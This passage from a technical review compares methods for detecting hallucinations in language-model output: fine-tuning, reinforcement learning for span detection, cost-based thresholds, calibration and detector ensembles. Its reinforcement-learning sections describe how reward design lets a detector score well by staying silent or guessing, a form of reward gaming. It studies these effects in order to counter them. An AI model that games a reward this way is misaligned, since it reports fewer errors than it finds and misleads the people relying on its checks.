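After fine-tuning on *MedHallu* alone, the model flagged half of the correct answers in *HaluEval* as hallucinations, twice as many as before fine-tuning. Recall barely changed, so counting only missed hallucinations would not have revealed the problem. Training on both datasets prevented the increase in false alarms.

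On datasets it wasn't trained on, HaluCheck 3B raised accuracy from 52.5% to 57.3% (DROP), from 56.1% to 62.5% (CovidQA) and from 55.2% to 57.7% (PubMedQA). PubMedQA isn't really a new domain, since *MedHallu* is built from it, yet the gain there was the smallest and could be due to chance. All three scores are low, given that guessing would score 50%. In Ravi and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning scored 58.2%, 75.2% and 70.7% on the same datasets. Without precision or recall figures, it is impossible to tell whether HaluCheck missed fewer errors on these datasets.

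In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small text classifier, on *HaluEval*, where it reached an F1 of 0.915. It failed completely to transfer to 106 scientific claims from the SciFact dataset, each paired with evidence that supports or contradicts it. We can work out the exact counts from the published accuracy and F1.

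| Starting model and training | Contradicted claims caught (of 37) | Supported claims flagged (of 69) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, *HaluEval* only | 37 | 69 |
| DeBERTa, *HaluEval* then SciFact | 32 | 51 |
| DeBERTa, SciFact only | 20 | 25 |
| PubMedBERT, SciFact only | 21 | 9 |

The detector trained on *HaluEval* flagged every claim, so it missed no errors but was useless. PubMedBERT, which was first trained on medical papers and then fine-tuned on only 484 SciFact examples, missed 16 of the 37 contradicted claims but was by far the best at telling contradicted claims from the rest.

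Medical fine-tuning doesn't always make a model better at detecting hallucinations. In *MedHallu*, general models given the source had an average F1 of 0.784, while chat models fine-tuned on medical material, but not on checking answers against a source, averaged 0.660.

### Shortcuts

The same DeBERTa detector shows that a high score can come from a shortcut. When Chundru and Biswas removed the source from the test inputs, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries, as it should, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on questions. The detector could evidently recognise *HaluEval*'s wrong answers without checking them against a source. Chundru and Biswas suggest that the wrong answers are implausible in themselves, but the detector could also have recognised the style of the model that wrote them.

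Length is one feature that may give away hallucinated answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that these answers tend to be longer, both in its main datasets and in *HaluEval*, and that simple length statistics often matched more complex detectors. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) measured word overlap between hallucinated and reference answers, and this measure alone had an AUROC of 0.98 on *HaluEval* and 0.71 on *MedHallu*. It needs the reference answer, which a detector in use wouldn't have, so it exaggerates how much a detector could gain from wording alone. But it does show how much the two sets of answers differ in *HaluEval*.

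Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested 22 detection methods, most of them based on a model's internal activity, on *RAGTruth*'s naturally written answers. None had an AUROC above 0.57, although methods that exploited the wording had reached 0.85 to 1.00 on datasets with constructed answers.

### A fine-tuning run

A company that wants to check its chatbot's answers against policy documents could proceed as follows:

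1. **Split the documents before making examples.** Put each document in the training, validation or final test set, never in two of them. Otherwise the detector can memorise which claims about a document are wrong.
2. **Mix constructed and natural errors.** Make contrasting pairs from the documents, and add errors that staff found in real chatbot answers. About half of the examples should be sound, including some with unusual wording.
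3. **Check the hardest labels by hand.** Start with the "hallucinated" answers that MiniCheck scores as well supported, since some may contain no error.
4. **Test the untrained model first.** Give it the same prompt and the same source text as the trained one will get, to avoid HaluCheck's unclear baseline.
5. **Start with supervised training.** It is simpler, and none of these studies shows that DPO works better for detectors. If DPO follows, use verdict pairs and let "supported" be the preferred verdict in half of them. If "unsupported" always wins, the model can satisfy the loss by flagging everything.
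6. **Measure recall and the false-positive rate after each pass through the data.** Keep the version that discriminates best on the validation set, and use the final test set only once.

The amount of data needed depends on the model. Lynx used 2,400 examples to train large models that could already do the task fairly well. Chundru and Biswas's small classifier flagged almost nothing when trained on 2,100 examples. When trained on 5,300, it had an F1 of 0.70, which they consider enough for a usable detector. But half the examples in their test set were hallucinated, so flagging everything would have given almost the same score.

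| Sign during testing | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and false alarms rise together, and d′ doesn't | Over-flagging | Add sound examples and check the balance of preferred verdicts |
| On a half-hallucinated test, F1 is close to 0.667 and accuracy close to 50% | The detector flags nearly everything | Return to an earlier version or a larger model |
| Scores barely change without the source | A shortcut in the answers | Rewrite sound and hallucinated answers with the same model |
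| Answer length alone predicts the label | A shortcut in length | Match the lengths within each pair |
| Recall is high on constructed errors and low on natural ones | The detector has learned how the errors were made | Add natural errors to the training data |
| False alarms jump on a new type of document | Poor transfer | Add examples of that type, including sound ones |

Testing a detector without the source requires facts that the model can't already know. If the chatbot's policy gives a 30-day refund period and an altered answer gives 45 days, the detector shouldn't be able to tell which number is right without seeing the policy. If it still can, it is using some other clue and will probably miss the same error when a real chatbot makes it.

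## Using reinforcement learning without teaching the detector to stay silent

Supervised fine-tuning needs a correct output for the detector to copy. Annotators marked the hallucinated words in *RAGTruth* but didn't write out their reasoning, so a detector that should reason first has no reasoning to copy. In reinforcement learning, the detector writes several attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Su and colleagues, at Apple and National Taiwan University, built a detector called RL4HS this way after their pilot showed that repeated attempts often include a good one.

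The method can also increase misses. Under a common scoring rule, reporting no errors is often the safest way to score well.

### Span-F1 and the reward

RL4HS lists the exact words it classifies as hallucinated. Span-F1 is the usual F1 score, calculated by comparing the characters in those words with the characters annotators marked.

In the claim "The library bought 40 microscopes from Zeiss and sold them to schools", only "sold" is wrong, because the library lent the microscopes.

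| Words the detector marks | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sold" | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| "sold them" | 44% | 100% | 0.62 |
| "sold them to schools" | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |
| "Zeiss" | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Nothing | – | 0% | 0 |

Near-match errors are often only a word or two long, so flagging a few extra words lowers the score sharply even when the detector has found the error.

The reward for an attempt is its span-F1, except when the text has no hallucinations and the detector lists nothing. Span-F1 is undefined in that case, and the reward is 1. If the detector marks anything in a text without hallucinations, the reward is 0. The detector can therefore get the full reward on such a text by returning an empty list, while on a text with hallucinations it must mark exactly the right characters.

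### How GRPO uses the reward

Su and colleagues trained RL4HS with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method first used for mathematical reasoning. The detector makes a group of attempts at the same text, 16 in their case. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

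Here R is the attempt's own reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The effect grows with the size of the advantage.

Consider two groups of four attempts, one at a sound text and one at a hallucinated text.

| Text | Attempts | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Three empty lists, one wrong mark | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
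| Hallucinated | One empty list, two wrong marks, one partly right mark | 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

For the sound text, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so an empty list gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.43 = 0.58. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, use a shortcut for cases where each attempt is scored only as right or wrong. A right attempt gets √(number wrong / number right), and a wrong one gets −√(number right / number wrong). With three right and one wrong, the shortcut gives the same +0.58 and −1.73.

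An empty list never gets a lower advantage than a wrong mark on the same text. If the text contains a hallucination, both get a reward of 0, and only a mark that overlaps the error gets more. If the text has no hallucinations, the empty list gets the highest possible reward.

The partly right mark gets a large advantage, so training also encourages the detector to find errors, but less strongly than it encourages silence. On the hallucinated text, the three attempts that marked something have an average advantage of +0.19, and the empty list has −0.58. The gap is 0.77 in favour of marking, while on the sound text it is 2.31 in favour of silence. If a detector can't tell the two texts apart, as often happens with near-match errors, these groups push it toward silence three times as hard as toward marking.

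Su and colleagues found this imbalance in the model before training. On all three *RAGTruth* tasks (summaries, answers to questions, and descriptions written from business records), attempts that reported no hallucination had a higher average advantage than attempts that reported one. During GRPO training, precision stayed high while recall gradually fell. Sound and hallucinated texts had equal weight in training, so an excess of sound texts can't explain the fall in recall.

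The detector also learns little from errors it almost never finds. When every attempt in a group scores 0, every advantage is 0 too, and the detector learns nothing from that text. If each attempt has a 5% chance of overlapping the error, a group of 16 attempts will contain at least one success 56% of the time, and a group of eight only 34% of the time.

### Why a smaller reward for silence changes nothing

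An obvious fix is to give an empty list on a sound text a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. But all attempts in a group concern the same text, so this multiplies every reward in a sound text's group by the same number, c. The mean and the standard deviation are also multiplied by c, and it cancels:

(cR − c × mean) / (c × standard deviation) = (R − mean) / standard deviation

With rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the advantages are still +0.58 three times and −1.73.

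Su and colleagues instead scale the advantage after this calculation, so the calculation cannot cancel the change. Their method, class-aware policy optimization (CAPO), multiplies the advantages for sound texts by a factor α and leaves those for hallucinated texts unchanged. With their α of 0.5, the sound text's advantages become +0.29 three times and −0.87 once, and the gap in favour of silence shrinks from 2.31 to 1.15.

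In this example, an α of one third would make the two pushes equal. The right value depends on how often the detector's marks hit the error, so Su and colleagues chose α by testing on validation data. Too small a value could make the detector flag too much. *Fast and Faithful* reports that problem in supervised training, where giving much more weight to hallucinated words raised recall but caused too many false alarms.

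### What RL4HS gained

The table gives averages over the three *RAGTruth* tasks for a 7B model. The last two columns are calculated from recall and precision, assuming for d′ that one character in twenty is hallucinated. Assuming one in ten instead lowers every d′ but does not change their order.

| Training | Recall | Precision | Span-F1 | Sound characters marked per 100 hallucinated ones | d′ |
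|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 47.0% | 54.1% | 50.1 | 40 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 47.3% | 64.9% | 54.2 | 26 | 2.14 |
| CAPO | 51.2% | 62.9% | 55.9 | 30 | 2.18 |

GRPO made the detector better at telling hallucinated words from sound ones, but this only reduced false alarms, and the detector still missed 53% of the hallucinated text. CAPO mostly lowered its threshold for flagging text again. For every 100 hallucinated characters, CAPO caught four more than GRPO but also wrongly flagged about five more sound ones. Compared with supervised training, though, CAPO reduced both misses and false alarms.

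The gain over GRPO is clearest for descriptions of businesses, where recall rose from 48.8% to 54.9%, far more than it varied between runs. For answers to questions, recall rose from 52.1% to 56.5%, but the standard deviations were 4.5 and 7.3 points, so that rise could be due to chance.

Su and colleagues also tried leaving out the division by the standard deviation, so that a smaller reward for an empty list would have an effect. As they lowered this reward from 1 to 0.5 and then 0.1, recall rose from 45.8% to 49.4% and then 52.3%, while precision fell from 64.1% to 62.2% and then 53.6%. (Their discussion describes the opposite trend, but the figures show what a smaller reward for an empty list should do.) They conclude that this approach is worse than GRPO, yet with a reward of 0.5 its span-F1 was 54.7, slightly higher than GRPO's 54.2. CAPO's lead of 1.2 points over this simpler method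 is small given how much the results for questions varied.

A 7B model trained with reinforcement learning on a third of the examples had an average span-F1 of 54.2, higher than the supervised model trained on all of them. On PsiloQA, another dataset with marked spans, RL4HS scored 75.5, compared with 73.0 for supervised training.

RL4HS and supervised training had the same F1 (77.1) at judging whether an answer contains any hallucination. Someone who only needs to know which answers to reject may gain nothing from RL4HS, although methods with the same F1 can have different miss rates.

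The trained model caught the false claim about catering that the untrained one had missed in the restaurant article, but its reasoning is less convincing. It calls the claim inconsistent with the data and suggests a "typo", without stating what the record lists. In another example, the model converts 23:00 to 9 p.m. and flags a comedy club's Friday hours as an error, although the article correctly gives them as 6 to 11 p.m. The reward checks only the final list, so it can't directly discourage bad reasoning that leads to a good list. *RLSeek* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on grounding the reasoning in evidence.

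### Hints from a teacher

Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, tried to make training useful for texts on which every attempt fails. Their method, developed at the company Patsnap, adds a larger model that acts as a teacher during training:

1. The detector reasons about the text and lists the hallucinated words.
2. A program calculates the span-F1. If it is high enough (0.6 in their tests), the attempt ends.
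3. If it is lower, the teacher gives feedback 60% of the time. The teacher can see the correct answer but has instructions not to reveal it. It points out the first faulty step in the reasoning and asks a leading question.
4. The detector tries again, for up to six tries in all.
5. The reward is the average span-F1 of the tries, reduced by 20% of its value for each try after the first.

If the detector accepted the claim that the library sold the microscopes, the teacher might write: "In step 2 you checked only that the microscopes went to schools. According to the source, how did the schools get them?" A later try can then succeed in a group where every try would otherwise have scored 0, so the detector can learn from the difference in scores.

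In actual use, the detector works without the teacher and answers once, so training reduces the reward for extra tries to discourage reliance on hints. A detector that scores 0.6 and then 0.7 averages 0.65 but gets a reward of 0.52, while one that scores 0.65 on its only try gets the full 0.65. The reduction doesn't cancel in the advantage formula because it differs between attempts at the same text.

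Dong and colleagues compared SOPO with other ways of training the same 4B model. They also list GPT-5, which had no training for this task. The figures cover the whole *RAGTruth* test set, and the last two columns are calculated as before.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Span-F1 | Sound characters marked per 100 hallucinated ones | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 4B | 59.9% | 57.5% | 58.7 | 44 | 2.24 |
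| GRPO, 4B | 55.1% | 66.4% | 60.2 | 28 | 2.31 |
| CAPO, 4B | 58.7% | 62.2% | 60.4 | 36 | 2.30 |
| SOPO, 4B | 59.8% | 67.3% | 63.3 | 29 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5 | 71.1% | 30.7% | 42.9 | 160 | 1.93 |

SOPO's span-F1 is 4.6 points higher than that of supervised training, and the whole gain comes from precision. SOPO discriminates better and raises fewer false alarms, but its recall is no higher, so it doesn't reduce misses. GRPO alone raised misses by almost five points, and CAPO reversed most of that increase.

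GPT-5 missed the smallest share of hallucinated text, 29% compared with 40% for SOPO, but more than half of the text it marked was sound. It could still be the better choice if people check every mark and a miss would do serious harm. Its precision may also be unfairly low, because the 4B models learned from *RAGTruth*'s annotators which words to mark and GPT-5 didn't.

Dong and colleagues ran each trained detector ten times on the test set. SOPO's average span-F1 was 63.3, compared with 59.8 for CAPO and 59.5 for GRPO, so its lead isn't due to a lucky run. However, they didn't repeat the training, which can also produce varying results. The benefit was smaller for an 8B model, where SOPO's span-F1 was 61.0 compared with GRPO's 60.6, and its recall was lower, at 56.5% compared with 58.0%.

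The detector's performance depended on the form of the hints. Recall was 59.8% with the full feedback, 57.2% with only the question and 55.2% with only the criticism, the last of which was about the same as GRPO without a teacher. When the teacher could reveal facts from the answer, span-F1 fell from 63.3 to 61.7.

It isn't clear whether SOPO helps with the shortest errors. Dong and colleagues report little benefit for the shortest 0.5% of hallucinated spans, which are mostly wrong numbers or dates. For the next 0.5%, span-F1 was 0.56 with SOPO, up from 0.31 with GRPO. But the test set has only 943 hallucinated answers, so each group probably contains about five examples.

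Dong and colleagues also object to CAPO because scaling advantages after the group calculation can make their average nonzero, which can destabilize training. This can happen when the scaling factor differs between attempts at the same text. But CAPO, as Su and colleagues describe it, uses one factor for the whole group, so the average stays at zero (3 × 0.29 − 0.87 = 0). Dong and colleagues did find instability, but in a version of SOPO that scaled attempts by their number of tries.

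### Whole answers

Many users need a verdict on each answer, not a list of words. Dong and colleagues report this for their 4B models. So do Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, who trained a different 4B detector at Huawei to help train models that write text. We can work out the counts below from their recall and precision, since 943 of the 2,700 test answers contain a hallucination. (The counts for the untrained Huawei model come from its recall and F1, because the overall precision printed for it doesn't fit its other scores.)

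| Detector | Hallucinated answers missed (of 943) | Sound answers flagged (of 1,757) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patsnap, supervised | 132 | 161 | 2.41 |
| Patsnap, GRPO | 184 | 104 | 2.42 |
| Patsnap, CAPO | 143 | 164 | 2.35 |
| Patsnap, SOPO | 171 | 105 | 2.47 |
| Huawei, untrained | 182 | 336 | 1.74 |
| Huawei, supervised | 413 | 124 | 1.63 |
| Huawei, reinforcement learning with verdict reward only | 257 | 143 | 2.00 |
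| Huawei, reinforcement learning with verdict and span reward | 268 | 111 | 2.10 |

Among the Patsnap models, the one with supervised training missed the fewest hallucinated answers. SOPO missed 39 more but raised 56 fewer false alarms, and its F1 was almost the same (84.8 vs. 84.7). The models' d′ values are also close, so they differ mainly in their thresholds for flagging an answer.

After training, the Huawei model was better at telling hallucinated answers from sound ones, and its F1 rose from 74.6 to 78.1. False alarms fell by about two-thirds, but missed hallucinations rose from 182 to 268. A developer who looked only at F1 would not notice that increase.

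The Huawei detector still missed hallucinations in 257 answers when its reward depended only on whether the verdict was right, so the reward for spans wasn't the main reason for the misses. The verdict-only reward treats misses and false alarms equally, but about two-thirds of the training answers in the *RAGTruth* tasks it used are sound, so "no hallucination" is more often right when the detector is unsure. Balancing the training data, as Su and colleagues did, is therefore worthwhile with either reward.

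*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) also uses a right-or-wrong reward, so nobody has to mark spans. But a detector can get the right verdict for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues point out that GRPO gives a lucky guess the same credit as a reasoned answer, and that guesses succeed more often when there are few possible answers. With two verdicts, a random guess is right half the time. If the detector flags the microscope claim because it wrongly objects to "Zeiss", a verdict reward gives it full credit, while a span-F1 reward gives it 0. Wang and colleagues tested mathematics and search tasks, not hallucination detection. In the Huawei tests, though, a span-F1 reward improved the location of errors from 44.4 to 50.4.

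### Tasks left out of training

Su and colleagues trained RL4HS on two of the three *RAGTruth* tasks and tested it on the third, repeating this for each task. Its span-F1 was higher than that of general reasoning models such as Qwen3 14B and QwQ 32B, but lower than that of the version trained on all three tasks. The researchers don't report recall for this test. The three tasks share annotators and text-writing models, so switching between them is a smaller change than switching to a new company's documents.

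The Huawei detector's training left out the business descriptions, so its results on them show how well the training transferred. Before training, the model caught 86% of the hallucinated answers and flagged 28% of the sound ones. After reinforcement learning, it caught 77% and flagged 12%, so it discriminated better but missed more hallucinations. Supervised training transferred much worse in this test, with the model catching 52% of the hallucinated answers and flagging 21% of the sound ones.

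Dong and colleagues tested their detectors on four other datasets, again with ten runs each.

| Dataset and measure | GRPO | CAPO | SOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA, span-F1 | 72.5 | 72.7 | 73.9 |
| Math-Shepherd, span-F1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 89.0 |
| LLM-AggreFact, balanced accuracy | 72.6% | 75.3% | 75.9% |
| HaluEval, accuracy | 67.5% | 69.2% | 69.8% |

SOPO had the highest average on all four, but its lead over CAPO is clearly larger than chance would explain only on Math-Shepherd and HaluEval. Math-Shepherd contains step-by-step solutions to maths problems. Dong and colleagues kept only the 614 of 1,000 solutions on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with every label, which probably removed many of the hardest. The comparison leaves out supervised training and doesn't report recall, so we can't tell from it whether reinforcement learning reduced misses on new material.

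### What to watch during training

Average reward can rise while the detector gets worse at catching errors. Suppose half of the validation texts are sound. Early in training, the detector returns an empty list for 80% of the sound texts and has an average span-F1 of 0.50 on the hallucinated ones, so its average reward is 0.65. Later, it returns an empty list for 95% of the sound texts and its span-F1 on the hallucinated ones drops to 0.40, but its average reward rises to 0.675.

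A developer should therefore track sound and hallucinated texts separately.

| What to track on validation data | Warning sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, and the share of hallucinated texts with an empty list | Recall falls and empty lists become more common | Use a smaller α or return to an earlier version |
| Share of sound texts with any mark | It rises along with recall | Use a larger α |
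| Share of hallucinated texts where every attempt scores 0 | It stays high | Make more attempts per text or add hints |
| Variety of the attempts (entropy) | It approaches zero | Stop, or change the training so that attempts stay varied |
| Length of the reasoning | It grows but the results don't improve | Lower the reward for long attempts |

Entropy matters because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts. If the attempts are nearly identical, their rewards are too, and further training changes little. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the entropy of GRPO and CAPO was close to zero by step 600, while SOPO's stayed higher. GRPO's reasoning also grew longer during training. On the test set it averaged 1,250 tokens per answer, compared with 751 for SOPO, which had better results.

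Su and colleagues kept the version of each model that performed best on validation data. If misses matter most, a developer can instead set a limit on false alarms and keep the version with the highest recall within that limit.

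## Setting the threshold and combining detectors

Most detectors have a default threshold, usually set to flag any text more likely than not to contain a hallucination. This default is right only if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. For many users a miss does much more harm, and the ratio of the two harms determines how far to lower the threshold.

### The cost rule

Suppose a detector gives the probability p that an answer contains a hallucination, and correct verdicts cost nothing. Passing the answer has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_false alarm < p × C_miss, which rearranges to:

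p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

This applies a general principle from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which is to predict the class with the lowest expected cost. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05.

A company can find this ratio by asking how many sound answers it would have staff reread to catch one more error. At a threshold of 1/21, about one in 21 borderline answers is hallucinated, so staff reread about 20 sound ones for each error they find there.

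### Two judges with the same score

Decision models are built to return the kind of probability this rule needs. They choose from a fixed list of verdicts and give a probability for each. They write no text, so they are fast and cheap to run. Liu and colleagues compared five of them with GPT-6 Sol, an ordinary generative model that had to state its own probabilities. The test had 9,852 items from six datasets and covered five types of hallucination. The table gives balanced accuracy.

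| Type of hallucination | Datasets | Best decision model | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | FAVABench, HADTest | 78.9% (Perplexity's Decider) | 81.6% |
| Invents or overstates facts | FAVABench, HADTest | 82.7% (GPT-6 Luna) | 82.0% |
| Conflicts with the source or adds to it | *RAGTruth* | 82.7% (Decider) | 82.7% |
| Contradicts itself | ContraDoc, ROSCOE | 73.3% (Decider) | 77.1% |
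| Breaks an instruction | IF-RewardBench | 71.1% (Decider) | 78.9% |

Judging every item cost $0.21 with the Decider and $30.80 with GPT-6 Sol.

When checking text against a source, the two judges tie in balanced accuracy but make opposite mistakes. The last two columns below show the results expected from their error rates, and from those of a third judge, TypeSafe's Jev, on 1,000 answers of which 50 are hallucinated.

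| Judge | Miss rate | False-positive rate | d′ | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 2.33 | 16 | 30 |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 1.88 | 10 | 137 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 2.12 | 3 | 274 |

Replacing the Decider with GPT-6 Sol prevents about 13 misses and adds about 243 false alarms, or 19 for each miss prevented. The Decider is therefore the better choice if a miss does less harm than 19 false alarms, and GPT-6 Sol if it does more. At these thresholds, Jev is never the best choice of the three, however misses and false alarms are weighted.

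The break-even point is 19 false alarms per missed hallucination because there are 19 sound answers for each hallucinated one. When two judges tie in balanced accuracy, the difference in their miss rates equals the difference in their false-positive rates, so the break-even point depends only on the mix of answers. In the *RAGTruth* test, where 943 of the 2,675 answers are hallucinated, it is below two false alarms. The ranking of the same two judges could therefore reverse when a company moves from a benchmark to its own chatbot.

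A user might also keep the Decider and lower its threshold. If its scores followed normal curves with equal spread, it would miss about 4% of hallucinated answers at GPT-6 Sol's false-positive rate, fewer than GPT-6 Sol does. But lowering the threshold works only if the errors the Decider misses score close to those it catches.

### Errors made with high confidence

GPT-6 Sol shows how a lower threshold can fail. It made 69% of its errors with a confidence of 0.9 or more. Suppose it passes a hallucinated answer with 97% confidence, which means it puts the probability of a hallucination at 3%. Even the cost rule's threshold of 0.05 would let this answer through. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 can recover only misses made with less than 90% confidence, and just 31% of GPT-6 Sol's errors fall below that level. (These shares combine misses and false alarms over all five types, so the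 share for misses alone may differ.)

A threshold below 0.1 would catch some of the rest, but GPT-6 Sol is this confident in 88% of its decisions, so many sound answers have equally low scores. The decision models other than GPT-6 Luna made only 10–30% of their errors at this level of confidence, which leaves more room to adjust their thresholds.

The cost rule also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the answers scored at 5% really are hallucinated. Liu and colleagues fitted a calibration slope for each judge, which is 1 when its probabilities are about right and lower when they are too extreme. GPT-6 Sol's median slope was 0.36. If the slope were the only fault, about 26% of the answers it scored at 5% would be hallucinated. To apply the cost rule's threshold of 0.05, a user would have to flag everything it scored above 0.0002, which is too small to show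 up in probabilities written to two decimal places.

Software can rescale the probabilities to match observed frequencies, but the correction may not carry over to new data. Li, Miao and colleagues (*JEV-as-a-Judge*, 2026) fitted one such correction, temperature scaling, separately for three benchmarks. On new items, it made Jev's probabilities more accurate for HaluEval but less accurate for the other two. Liu and colleagues also found differences between datasets, which explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, compared with 15% for the choice of decision model.

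Calibrated probabilities also become inaccurate when the share of hallucinated answers changes. Suppose half the answers used for calibration are hallucinated, but only 5% of those in use are. An answer scored at 50% then has about a 5% chance of being hallucinated, if the errors are otherwise of the same kind. Multiplying the detector's odds by the new ratio of hallucinated to sound answers, then dividing by the old ratio, corrects for the change.

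Good calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. If 5% of answers are hallucinated, a detector that gives every answer a 5% score is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are hallucinated. In *HalluScan* (2026), the best-calibrated method had an average gap of 0.083 between stated probability and observed frequency, but its AUROC was only 0.527, close to chance. Another method had a larger gap, 0.372, but a better AUROC, 0.638. Rescaling can correct the second method's probabilities, but it can't make the first method better at ranking answers.

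### Subtle errors need their own check

A threshold that works for obvious errors may miss most subtle ones. Liu and colleagues broke down the share of hallucinated texts that each judge caught.

| Kind of error | Decider | Jev | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RAGTruth*, at least one evident error | 71% | 82% | 98% | 95% |
| *RAGTruth*, subtle errors only | 42% | 55% | 97% | 78% |
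| ContraDoc, contradicting sentence inserted | 91% | 84% | 73% | 93% |
| ContraDoc, sentence replaced by a contradicting one | 32% | 29% | 25% | 53% |

GPT-6 Luna seems to handle subtle RAGTruth errors well only because it also flags 70% of the sound answers. The drop on ContraDoc is larger, perhaps because replacing a sentence removes the statement that would most clearly conflict with the new one.

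Answers with fewer errors are also easier to miss. The Decider caught 96% of *RAGTruth* answers with three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one. Only 77 of the 943 hallucinated answers in this test had only subtle errors, so these answers barely affect the overall miss rate. Anyone mainly concerned about subtle errors should set the threshold on a sample with many more of them.

### Voting and flagging if any detector objects

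Setting a threshold on one detector can't help with an error that the detector scores as very likely correct, but a second detector might catch it. The gain depends on how the detectors' results are combined and how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose three detectors each miss 30% of hallucinated answers and flag 5% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
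|---|---|---|
| One detector | 30% | 5% |
| Flag if at least two object | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| Flag if any objects | 2.7% | 14.3% |

Taking a majority vote and flagging text when any detector flags it both improve discrimination here. The majority vote mostly removes false alarms, so the second rule is much better at reducing misses. If the three detectors always made the same errors, neither rule would change anything.

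Real detectors are somewhere in between. If the Decider and GPT-6 Sol erred independently on *RAGTruth*, both would be wrong on about 1.3% of answers. Liu and colleagues report that both were wrong on 4%.

Flagging an answer when either of these two judges flags it would therefore add very little. The published overlap between their errors implies that both were wrong on the same 101 to 108 answers. GPT-6 Sol missed only about 56 hallucinated answers, and the Decider wrongly flagged only about 56 sound ones, so they could share at most about 112 errors. The Decider must therefore have missed at least 45 of the 56 hallucinated answers that GPT-6 Sol missed, and adding it could lower GPT-6 Sol's miss rate from 5.9% to 4.8% at best. On this dataset, the two judges behave almost like one detector with two thresholds, although different companies made them and only one writes text.

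Liu and colleagues tested a majority vote of the three best decision models for each type, but not a rule that flags text when either of two models flags it. The vote's balanced accuracy was about one point higher than the best single model's on the two factual types but lower on the other three, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Calling the third model only when the first two disagree gives the same verdicts at about half the cost.

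Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

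Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On a second dataset, the majority vote did clearly worse than the best model, at 77.7% against 84.2%. People disagree about many of these items, so judges may share fewer errors on clearer cases.

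### Asking a second detector only when the first is unsure

A confidence cascade calls a second detector only when the first has low confidence. In Liu and colleagues' best cascade on *RAGTruth*, the Decider passed its least confident 20% of answers to Jev. This raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%, at about 1% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. When they chose the share to pass on using one part of the data and tested it on another, balanced accuracy was 84.2%. That is still better than the Decider alone, but the lead over GPT-6 Sol could be due to chance. On texts that contradict themselves, no cascade beat the Decider.

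The gain on *RAGTruth* may come from a lower threshold for flagging errors. The Decider flags few answers and Jev flags more readily, so passing doubtful answers to Jev probably increases both correct flags and false alarms. Under the normal-curve assumption, the Decider alone could reach a balanced accuracy of about 88% with a better threshold. Liu and colleagues' control, which passed on random answers instead of doubtful ones, doesn't rule out the threshold explanation. A fair test would compare the cascade with the Decider alone at the same false-positive rate.

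A cascade also can't correct the first detector's confident errors, because it never sends them to the second detector. Sending them might not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined how three language-model judges ruled on 84 of Jev's most confident errors in grading essays, dialogue and other texts against a rubric. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors had been independent. With these judges as the second stage, no cascade that started with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. Where several people had rated the text, they had disagreed on most of the confident errors, so some of these may be matters of opinion.

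Cascades are more reliable as a way to save money. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Jev judged answers from HaluEval and sent GPT-6 Astra the 17% on which its confidence was below 0.9. The cascade kept 99.8% of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy for 20% of its fee.

To reduce misses, the second detector has to read doubtful answers that the first one passed, not only those it flagged.

### Detectors that use different signals

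Adding a detector that uses a different kind of evidence may help more than adding another judge that reads the same text. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) sort a model's wrong answers by cause and suggest which signal should reveal each type.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Signal that should reveal it |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | Varying answers, or the model's internal activity |
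| The model has learned something false | Comparison with an outside source, since the model may be confident and consistent |
| The model knows the fact, but a phrase in the question draws it to another answer | Removing the phrase and measuring how the model's preference changes |
| The model's reasoning is unstable | Disagreement between repeated answers, or internal activity |

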